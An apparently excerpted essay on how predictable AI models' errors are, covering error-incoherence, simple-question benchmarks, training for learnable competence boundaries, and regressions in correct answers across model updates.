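*Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test with probability p. Its expected squared error is 1 − p, which splits into a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). If the code always fails the test, all the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0. If the code passes 80% of the time, error-incoherence is 0.8.

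This variance is also the lowest possible Brier score for predicting whether the code will pass, so it limits how predictable a system can be, however simple its boundary is. Low error-incoherence doesn't make a boundary learnable, though, because the repeated failures may have nothing in common that a user could recognize.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more random on questions that led a model to reason for longer. Differences in difficulty between questions don't seem to fully explain this. When the researchers divided a model's attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were noticeably more random.

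Larger models' errors weren't reliably less random. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were less random on easy questions but, if anything, more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The amount of random error can still fall when its share of the total rises. If a model's error falls from 20% to 5% while the random share rises from 30% to 80%, the random part falls from 6 percentage points to 4.

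These models date from 2025, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same METR software task usually all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that much of the error on those tasks is repeatable.

Random errors have an easy remedy, since asking again often gives a different answer. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is impractical, though, when an AI agent takes actions that it can't undo, such as sending an email. Asking again doesn't fix repeatable errors, but a user can learn to expect them.

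Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short attempts. In Gans's theory, reasoning acts as a second, noisy estimate of the answer. If that estimate has an error of 0.5, combining it with the first estimate reduces an error of 2 to 0.4, but an error of 0.1 only to 0.08. Reasoning would then limit the worst failures and barely change the small ones. It can do this only if it adds new information, which seems difficult when the problem is seeing what is in a picture.

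### Easy questions that the best models miss

The strongest recent evidence that AI competence is still uneven comes from questions almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, some with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a photo that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

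The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variation in a family of prompts, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the share of families in which a model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong ranged from 7.6% to 80.1%.

Much of the drop for the best models is expected when more questions are asked. If a model has an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly, it will get all four right only 88.5% of the time. The drop still shows how the failures are distributed. A model that always failed on the same 3% of families and never on the others would have scored 97% on consistency. The top models instead failed at least once in about 14% of families on average, and none of them failed every time in any family. At this fine level,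 their failures look more like system B's than system A's.

The errors show more of a pattern when grouped into broad categories, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning also helped much less on visual questions than on those about text and symbols. Someone who double-checked every answer about a picture would catch most of the errors, but would spend most of that time on answers that were right. The exam can't show how often such errors occur in everyday use, because its designers chose questions partly for how surprising a failure would be.

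*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger weakness in mid-2026. Its 17 tasks require looking back and forth across a picture, for example to follow a tangled rope from end to end and list the labels along it. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and scored zero on 11 of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, got 3.5%. AI agents that could write their own image-processing programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%, but often failed to notice when a program had gone wrong.

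With only five questions per task, the results are weak evidence about any one task, but the overall gap is far too large to be chance. Users could also learn this weakness, because the rule that these models can't trace a line through a picture is short and would have had few exceptions. They would still have had to discover it, since a model's skill at programming doesn't suggest that it can't follow a rope.

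No scores for the GPT-6 generation on this exam appear to be public, and the rule may already be out of date. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45% on a test of reading specialized charts, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 71% and Gemini 4 Argon 71.6%. Reading charts is a different task from tracing ropes, but the increase suggests that models' vision is improving quickly.

### How fast known weaknesses disappear

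Other gaps that once looked likely to persist have closed within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

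ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it solved a game, but found that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted set-up, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. This counts against the idea that models can only do well on tasks close to their training data, since the designers built these games to be new.

Several other tests show the same pattern. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems. The website for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine people averaged 83.7%, used to claim that people outperformed every model, but that claim is now crossed out. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) counted the puzzles in the earlier ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored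 95.8% on them, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

However, the ARC-AGI-3 result depended heavily on the set-up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The same model could therefore be nearly perfect on the same games or fail more than a third of the test, depending on software that ordinary users never see. Users need to learn the competence boundary of the whole product, and a change in how the product manages memory can move that boundary as much as a new model can.

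ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A published test with a score draws developers' attention to a weakness and makes it easier to work on. The assumption that new knowledge lands at random is therefore probably too pessimistic about measured weaknesses, though it may be closer to the truth for unnoticed ones. In the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra completed ARC-AGI-3, it failed to answer consistently in about ten of the 136 families in Humanity's First Exam.

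## Training for a learnable boundary and what it costs

When developers know where a model is weak, they usually try to remove the weakness. They could also try to gather the failures that remain into a region users recognize, even if the system becomes somewhat less accurate. The case for doing this rests on five premises:

- *Users choose which tasks to delegate.* This is true of most people who use an assistant directly, though not where an employer's software sends tasks to an AI automatically.
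- *They choose by generalizing from what they have seen.* Vafa and colleagues found that these generalizations are regular enough for a program to predict.
- *The shape of the boundary affects how well they choose.* The Marvin game supports this for simple rules, but nobody appears to have tested it by varying the boundary of a current language model.
- *Training can change the shape.*
- *What users gain is worth more than the capability lost.*

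The claims about training and its drawbacks have the least evidence. The drawbacks are easier to discuss once we have estimated how much harm unpredictable errors do.

### What a known boundary is worth

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and a declined task earns 0. System A is right on a share a of tasks, and its user knows exactly which ones. The user delegates only those and earns a per task. System B has accuracy p and fails at random, so a user who gives it everything earns p − c(1 − p). The two systems are worth the same when

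p = (a + c) / (1 + c)

If A is 80% accurate and the penalty for an error is 4, A scores an average of 0.8 per task, and B needs 96% accuracy to match it. In general, if A's accuracy is a and the penalty is c, B's accuracy must be higher than A's by c(1 − a)/(1 + c). B's failure rate must therefore be lower than A's by a fraction c/(1 + c), which is four-fifths when the penalty is 4, half when it is 1, and zero when there is no penalty.

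The same formula gives the most accuracy a developer could give up for a learnable boundary without making the system less useful. If an error does four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, a system that fails at random on 10% of tasks has a net value of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per task. A system with a perfectly known boundary would be just as useful if it were right only half the time. If an error did only as much harm as a correct answer does good, it would have to be right 80% of the time.

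Users rarely know a boundary perfectly. If A's user recognizes only a share r of the tasks A will get wrong and delegates everything else, the extra accuracy B needs shrinks to r × c(1 − a)/(1 + c). With A at 80%, B needs the following accuracy to match it:

| Cost of an error | User recognizes all of A's failures | User recognizes half | User recognizes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
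| 1 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 80% |

The premium also shrinks when users learn too broad a rule. When each error subtracts 4, a user who avoids all of A's failures but also skips a quarter of the tasks A would get right earns 0.6 per task, which B matches at 92% accuracy.

When errors do great harm, knowing a system's boundary fully is more valuable, but knowing it partly may not be enough to make the system worth using. If an error does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, B would need 99.8% accuracy to match A when A's user knows its boundary perfectly. But A's user would have to recognize about 96% of its failures before using A did more good than harm. A learnable boundary could therefore help most in the fields where users have to learn it almost perfectly.

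The extra accuracy B needs also shrinks as systems improve. If A is 99% accurate and the penalty for an error is 4, B needs to be only 0.8 percentage points more accurate. The developer of a very accurate system can therefore justify giving up only a little accuracy to make its failures more regular.

### Training a classifier around its user

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained classifiers to maximize what a person and a classifier earn together. In their setting, the user sees a recommendation and the classifier's confidence in it, and then either accepts it or solves the task without help. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. If the user solves a share k of tasks correctly, accepting pays when the classifier's confidence is at least

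k − λ / (1 + c)

For a user who is always right, with an effort cost of 0.5 and an error cost of 1, this threshold is 75%. Below it, the user solves the task, so the classifier's answer makes no difference. Ordinary training still rewards accuracy on those cases. The team objective does not, so the classifier can be less accurate there in exchange for being confidently right about more of the cases the user will accept.

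The researchers tested this with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and with small neural networks. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, of which two covered credit risk, one criminal reoffending and one deaths in hospital. They scored the results by *expected utility*, which is calculated from the probability the classifier gives to the true answer, and by *empirical utility*, which is what the team would actually have earned.

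Expected utility, which the training maximized, rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Empirical utility rose in only three, all with artificial data, and fell in all eight combinations with real data. The two measures can diverge because a correct recommendation at 99% confidence has a higher expected utility than one at 80%, although the user accepts both and the empirical utility is the same. A classifier can therefore improve its training score by becoming more confident, without giving more correct recommendations.

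The worst result was on a credit dataset from the company FICO, where logistic regression's accuracy fell from 73% to 48% while expected utility rose from 0.487 to 0.500. A user who solves every task alone has a utility of exactly 0.5, and the classifier matched that by becoming uncertain about every task, so the user would always ignore it. The team's actual utility fell from 0.575 to 0.500, which means the classifier no longer helped. On the hospital data, the classifier lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, but the team's actual utility still fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

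To look for classifiers that might still be better for the team, Bansal and colleagues reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual earnings. On new data, earnings changed by −0.016 to 0.007 for the real datasets, compared with 0.034 and 0.068 for the artificial ones. Ordinary training had therefore missed only tiny gains on the real data, at least for models this simple.

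On most datasets, the gains in expected utility shrank as the penalty for errors rose, whereas under the break-even formula a known boundary becomes more valuable as the penalty rises. The two differ because these users already had a confidence figure for every case and could always solve the task perfectly, so a higher penalty only meant that they accepted fewer recommendations.

The experiment also involved no people. It assumed users who trust the confidence figure completely and always choose the best option. Although the method concentrates failures where confidence is low, those cases may share nothing that a person could recognize before asking. Bansal and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a version that would come closer to training for a learnable boundary. For example, Tesla drivers may learn to override Autopilot in certain weather or in sun glare, and training could count those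 conditions as ones the driver will handle.

Later work has used more realistic models of people. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assumed that people take an AI's advice only when their own confidence is below a threshold. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, added that people trust an AI less if it contradicts them when they feel sure. Amin and colleagues trained image classifiers on five kinds of everyday object, which people usually recognize with confidence, and five dog breeds, which people often confuse. People working without AI were right 65.1% of the time.

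| What the training aimed for | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of a person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| The team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Agreement with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| The two specialists above, with the more confident one answering | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Training the AI to improve the team's accuracy lowered its own accuracy by 4.9 points and raised the team's by 1.8 points. This supports the case for giving up some AI accuracy to help the team, but the researchers simulated the people using a pilot study with 4,644 judgments of 500 images. They also stopped training when the AI reached roughly human accuracy, so that the person would have something to contribute. With a fully trained classifier, the team might have had much less to gain.

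The pair of specialists did better than the single team-trained model on both measures, so the single model lost accuracy because it had to do two jobs. The pair was also more accurate without a person than with one. Giving up accuracy to help the team therefore makes sense mainly when a person has to make the final decision, for example because the law requires it.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly concludes that training an AI to supply what its user lacks can raise their joint accuracy without raising the AI's own. All these methods fit the AI to what people already know or believe, and none measures whether people get better at predicting where the AI fails.

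### Making a model easy to imitate

Another approach is to make the model itself simpler to describe. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks that a small decision tree could imitate. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. Their method, *tree regularization*, minimizes

prediction error + λ × Ω

where Ω is the average number of questions the imitating tree asks before it reaches an answer, and λ now sets how much simplicity counts. Training adjusts a network in small steps and needs to know how each step would change Ω, which building a tree doesn't reveal. The researchers therefore trained a second small network to estimate Ω from the first network's internal settings.

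They tested the method on sepsis patients' hospital records, HIV treatment outcomes and recorded speech. For a given tree size, their networks predicted better than networks simplified by standard methods. On the sepsis data, AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher when the trees used an average of 2 to 10 questions per prediction. On the real datasets, the trees' predictions matched the networks' in 81% to 93% of cases. On the speech recordings, training was only about 4% slower when they updated the second network once every 25 passes through the data.

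These comparisons are between equally simple networks, and a more complicated one could still predict better. How much accuracy is lost by keeping a network simple also depends on the design. To reach an AUC of 0.88 at predicting which patients would need a ventilator, one network needed a tree with 60 questions on average. When Wu and colleagues used the network only to correct a simpler model that people could already interpret, 28 questions were enough.

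However, the tree describes the network's decision boundary, not its competence boundary. It can still help an expert look for mistakes. A sepsis specialist noticed that one tree predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for others with organ failure, which made little clinical sense.

Developers could apply the same penalty to a tree that predicts the network's errors. This would target the competence boundary directly, but no one appears to have published a test of it. Developers would also need a different measure of success, because if the network is 90% accurate, a tree that always predicts "correct" is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the network's failures.

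A single small tree may not be enough to describe a system with many uses. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a separate tree for each of several predefined regions. Across many datasets, this gave simpler explanations than other methods without reducing accuracy. The idea suits the way people use general assistants, because a lawyer and a programmer don't need to learn the same boundary. Each region could have a simple rule even if the whole system had none.

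### What developers have tried with language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model to fail where people expect it to. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest research on training more predictable models, but their experiments only test predictors of existing models.

The most specific proposal comes from the *Nature* study of 32 models. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes it as changing the training objective to penalize errors on tasks people find easy more heavily than errors on hard ones. If this worked, more failures would occur on tasks where people already expect them, and users would have little to learn about where the system fails.

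Language models may already contain the information this requires. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used simple statistical tools to read difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models. On competition math problems, these readings correlated with human difficulty labels at about 0.88. In one small math model, the signal strengthened along with accuracy during reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models do much worse when asked outright how hard a question is for students, so their stated estimates may omit much of the information in their internal activity. But a model can represent difficulty without being more likely to fail on harder problems, and the leading models' errors on the Korean entrance exam were only loosely related to the students' errors.

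Other researchers have tried to make a model's behavior more predictable through its explanations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a second model, called a simulator, to predict from the first model's explanation how the first model will answer a changed version of a question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar test on models trained to explain unusual behavior and mistakes. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations were often confidently wrong about what would have changed the answer. Even a good explanation of this kind would help people decide whether to accept an answer more than whether to ask, because it comes with the answer.

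Much more often, developers collect training data for areas where a model is weak. *EvalTree* (2025) automates the search for these areas by sorting benchmark questions into a tree of skills described in ordinary language and picking out the skills where the model does poorly. Training data chosen this way improved models more than data chosen by other strategies.

Training meant to raise accuracy can also make the boundary harder to learn. Suppose new training data raises system A's accuracy on tables from 0% to 60%, and its overall accuracy from 80% to 92%. If a success gains 1 and an error loses 4, delegating a table still loses 1 on average, so a user who already avoids giving it tables gains nothing. That user benefits only once accuracy on tables passes 80%. Meanwhile, the rule "never give it a table" now has many exceptions, and someone who tries three tables has a 22% chance of seeing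 three successes and concluding that the problem is fixed. A newcomer who delegates everything does gain immediately, since the average value of a task rises from 0 to 0.6.

### Three kinds of cost

Whether learnability is worth training for depends on what the developer gives up. The most direct loss is in accuracy, when a model gets tasks wrong that it could have got right. Suppose a developer can choose between a system that fails at random on 5% of tasks and one that fails on a recognizable 15%. If a correct answer is worth 1, an error −4, and a task the user doesn't delegate 0, the first system is worth 0.75 per task. The second is worth 0.85 to a user who knows its boundary perfectly, but less than the first to a user who recognizes fewer than five-sixths of its failures. The second is also worse for anyone who can easily check the answers.

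A developer can instead have the system decline tasks it would sometimes get right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an assessor that rejected the data-reformatting tasks GPT-3 seemed least likely to get right, which raised accuracy on the rest from 55% to 69%. By the reported figures, the assessor avoided about 25 errors for each right answer lost, so it was worth using if an error did more than one twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer did good. Stricter rejection would lose more right answers for each error avoided. Because the assessor is separate from the model, users who would rather check everything can switch it off, which isn't possible when training has removed the model's ability to do the task.

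The remaining drawback is that training for a learnable boundary takes effort away from other improvements. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited amount of adjustment to a model, so effort used to balance its capabilities isn't available for raising the strongest ones. The size of this trade-off depends on how the capabilities interact inside the model. This result is theoretical and doesn't estimate the trade-off for any real system. In one measured case, tree regularization needed 4% more training time on the speech recordings, but those networks were tiny compared with a modern language model.

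None of these drawbacks is inevitable. A system is on the *Pareto frontier* between performance and predictability if no available system is better on one and at least as good on the other. Developers have to trade one for the other only when a system is on the frontier. Otherwise, they could improve one without worsening the other. Wu and colleagues give a reason to think that many systems aren't on the frontier. Large neural networks often have several solutions with similar accuracy, so a developer may be able to pick a simpler one with little loss of accuracy.

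Amin and colleagues study two goals for a model: agreeing with people who are confident and being right where people are unsure. They prove that when the best models for the two goals differ and the goals conflict, each further gain in agreement sacrifices more accuracy where people are unsure. The accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained grows without limit as the model approaches perfect agreement. Their proof covers simple models and a different goal from learnability, but the same pattern is plausible here. Making a model's failures more regular may reduce accuracy only slightly at first, then much more as the failures approach full regularity.

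Existing systems don't show a consistent tradeoff between accuracy and predictability. In the competition where AI agents searched for rewards, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. Among the 41 language models that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested, however, the models with the largest predictably valid regions were all in the top quarter for accuracy. Choosing a weaker model for its predictability would therefore have been a mistake in that group, although the accurate models' errors weren't necessarily more regular, because the measure favors accuracy. The ranking also changed with the tolerance for errors, so the best balance of accuracy and predictability differs from one user to another.

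### Should predictability come first?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers and users should put predictability before performance, for reasons that go beyond the results of individual tasks. People can't effectively control a system if they can't anticipate when it will need correcting. Courts may find it hard to assign liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Operating a system safely means using it only in conditions where it will predictably work.

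Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the safety argument with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other is better overall but fails at random. They consider the first safer because a person can take over after dark. The example is persuasive, but it depends on someone being available to drive.

When a model declines a task, often nobody else is available to help. If a medical model declines a case it would probably have diagnosed correctly, a patient who can't see a doctor may be worse off than if the model had tried. The same is true of a tenant who can't afford a lawyer when a legal model declines to help. People harmed by these refusals are also harder to notice than those harmed by errors, because they have no wrong answer to complain about.

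The break-even formula hides this harm by assuming that a declined task earns 0. If it earns d instead, B matches a perfectly known system A at an accuracy of

p = (a + (1 − a)d + c) / (1 + c)

When A is at 80% and each error is a loss of 4, B still needs 96% to match it if declining a task loses nothing (d = 0). If each declined task is a loss of 2, B needs only 88%. If leaving a task undone is as bad as getting it wrong, B needs 80%, and knowing A's boundary is worth nothing. If someone else can do the declined tasks at a gain of 0.5 each, B needs 98%.

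Underreliance may also already be more common than overreliance. Gor and colleagues cite a systematic review that found it more often, although the balance depended heavily on the context. This is a reason against making systems decline more often, but it doesn't show which problem does more harm in total, since accepting a wrong answer can do many times more harm than rejecting a right one.

The objection is strongest against making a system fail or decline on purpose, and much weaker against making its existing failures more regular. People who learn the boundary also learn where the system works, and Gans argues that adoption depends on whether users can find those regions. Knowing the boundary better could therefore reduce underreliance as well as overreliance.

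Strict priority for predictability would favor a system that always fails, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends that developers look for the best balance along the Pareto frontier. The right balance depends on who uses the system. A hospital with a specialist on call can hand over every case the model declines, but a rural clinic using the same model may have nobody to take them. The hospital and the clinic can set different thresholds if a separate assessor decides when the model declines, but the clinic can't recover an ability that developers have trained out of the model.

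## Keeping a learned boundary valid when the model is updated

What users learn about any boundary holds only until the developer replaces the model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose classifier is 95% accurate and who, after a year, has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. Because the doctor no longer double-checks the advice for these patients, she will now accept wrong advice about them.

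### What an update can break

Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if the new version is right on every task where the user trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with many users can't track each person's mental model, so they also define a *globally compatible* update, which keeps all of the old version's right answers. Few updates manage this, so they measure how close an update comes with a *compatibility* score:

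C = (tasks both versions get right) / (tasks the old version got right)

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 tasks right and the new one gets 85, but 10 of the tasks that now fail used to succeed. The new version keeps 70 of the 80 old successes, so its compatibility is 87.5%. It also fixes 15 of the 20 tasks the old version got wrong. With the Marvin game's payoffs, three users would earn these amounts per 100 tasks:

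| User | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything | 0 cents | 100 cents |
| Knows the old boundary perfectly and keeps acting on it | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Knows the current version's boundary perfectly | 320 cents | 340 cents |

The update helps a newcomer but hurts an expert who has learned the old boundary. Once she learns the new one, she earns only 20 cents more per 100 tasks than she did before. If she first acts on her old mental model for 100 tasks, she loses 200 cents and needs another 1,000 tasks to make up the loss.

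### Penalizing new errors

Ordinary training takes no account of what the previous version got right. The full version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), proposes a training objective that does. It adds a second penalty, called *dissonance*, to the usual one:

total penalty = L + λ × D

The total penalty for each example is L + λD. L is −log p, where p is the probability the new classifier gives to the correct answer. D equals L on examples the old classifier got right and zero on all others. A mistake on a formerly correct example therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as the same mistake on any other example. If the new classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 20%, L is 1.61. With λ set to 2, the total penalty is 4.83 if the old classifier was right and 1.61 if it was wrong. Developers can train versions with several values of λ and choose among them based on their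 performance and compatibility.

Bansal and colleagues first measured how compatible updates are without this penalty. They trained old classifiers on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Classifier and task | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression, credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
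| Logistic regression, hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network, reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network, credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network, hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

The lowest score, 40%, means that the new classifier got 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. A classifier's AUC can rise while it gives fewer right answers. If the old hospital classifier was right on more than 62.5% of patients, the new one must have been right on fewer. The table is therefore better evidence that retraining moves the boundary than that more accurate classifiers break users' trust. Real updates also seldom start from a model trained on 200 examples.

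Adding the penalty raised compatibility on all three tasks. With logistic regression, a developer could get the first half of the improvement with very little loss of performance, but the second half reduced performance more. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new classifier to imitate the old one's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old one was right. According to Bansal's thesis, penalizing new errors directly worked best.

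The penalty protects every case the old model got right, including those that nobody relied on. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) instead fits the penalty to individual users, to try to lose less accuracy for the same benefit. This is closer to local compatibility, but the developer has to maintain different versions for different users.

### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people in a 150-round version of the Marvin game, raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. For some workers the boundary stayed the same, and for others it shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so Marvin made no new kinds of error. A third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had previously labeled correctly.

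Workers with the incompatible update earned less than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, while those with the compatible update earned more. Earnings fell just after the incompatible update, then settled as workers learned the new boundary.

In this game, the incompatible update could earn even a worker who always knew the boundary perfectly at most 15 extra cents over the remaining 75 rounds, while a single wrong acceptance cost 16 cents. The experiment shows that a small gain in accuracy may not make up for the losses during relearning when errors carry large penalties and time is short. Workers might have done better with the incompatible update if the gain had been larger or the penalties smaller.

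### Negative flips

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in image recognition. They define a *negative flip* as a picture that the old version labels correctly and the new one labels wrongly. Their negative flip rate is a share of all pictures, so in the example above it would be 10%, although the new version gets wrong 12.5% of the cases the old one got right.

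Retraining can cause negative flips without improving accuracy. Two copies of one network, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate on the test pictures but gave different answers on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the pictures and correct errors on as many others, so users would have to learn a new boundary for a model that was no more accurate.

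Positive-congruent training is any method that aims to reduce both errors and negative flips. Yan and colleagues tried a penalty with the same form as dissonance, with inconsistent results. When they replaced a small network with a larger one, the penalty reduced errors and lowered negative flips from 4.89% to 3.78%. When they retrained a network of the same size on photos of plants and animals, the penalty increased negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%.

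Their preferred method, *focal distillation*, trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs, with six times as much weight on pictures the old network got right. When the new network was larger than the old one, this method reduced negative flips to 2.90% and raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%. By these figures, the new network made 2.0 fewer new errors per hundred pictures than with ordinary training, but it also corrected about 2.5 fewer of the old network's errors. Someone still acting on the old boundary would benefit from the reduction in new errors and probably not notice the missed corrections.

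Averaging the outputs of 16 networks worked better still. When the old and new versions both did this, retraining caused negative flips on only 1.70% of pictures, compared with 6.44% for single networks. Both versions were also more accurate than single networks. But running 16 networks for every picture takes too much computation for most products.

### Compatible updates for language models

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They studied products that combine a general model with an adapter, a small add-on trained for one task. When the general model changes, the developer has to retrain the adapter, and some tasks that used to work stop working. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the questions were negative flips,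 which the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong.

MUSCLE trains the new adapter further, teaching it to match the new version wherever it predicts the next piece of text correctly and the old version wherever it doesn't. In the Llama update, this reduced the negative flip rate by 40%, to 6.10%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. Part of the reduction came from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors overall also tends to make fewer on questions the old version got right. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. After that adjustment, the reduction is about 21%.

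The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. When the old version solved only 3.4% of a set of school math problems, imitating it lowered the new version's accuracy by 3 points and barely reduced negative flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues also want versions to agree when both are wrong, because people may have learned to handle a familiar mistake. For example, someone who knows that an assistant always gives dates in American order can correct them quickly, but would have to learn a new correction if a new version made a different mistake.

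Developers can also limit negative flips when they teach a model to decline. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold for declining by checking how many formerly correct answers the model would lose. This keeps a more cautious model from withholding help that people had come to rely on.

### How often language models regress

The most recent measurements come from Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They gave successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's. The accuracies in this table are averages of two test sets, and the compatibility scores are calculated from those averages.

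| Update | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48.3% | 48.9% | 2.3% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 52.8% | 58.0% | 5.7% | 89% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.4% | 38.3% | 6.7% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.8% | 45.8% | 22.6% | 62% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 58.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% | 52% |

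Yu and colleagues describe the negative flips as shares of the old version's correct grades, but their figures are consistent with the models' accuracies only as shares of all grades. The share of correct grades lost is therefore higher than the reported figures. GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini got right. Even the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, which raised accuracy by 15 points, lost 29% of the old version's correct grades.

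Some of these changes are shifts in judgment rather than lost abilities, since a stricter grader will disagree with a human more often without understanding less. Negative flips also depended on the instructions. When models had to work through a list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 28.0% to 11.5%, while Gemini's rose in the update from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash. To know whether an update will affect them, users therefore have to test it with their own instructions.

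*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) covers more kinds of task, but only small open models released between 2023 and 2025, without extended reasoning. Across five updates, the share of formerly correct answers that became wrong ranged from 2.6% on a set of school math problems to 55.2% on harder ones, although accuracy rose in both cases. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, every update lost between 24.7% and 29.3% of the old version's right answers. Many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which users could not have learned to rely on, so these percentages overstate the harm.

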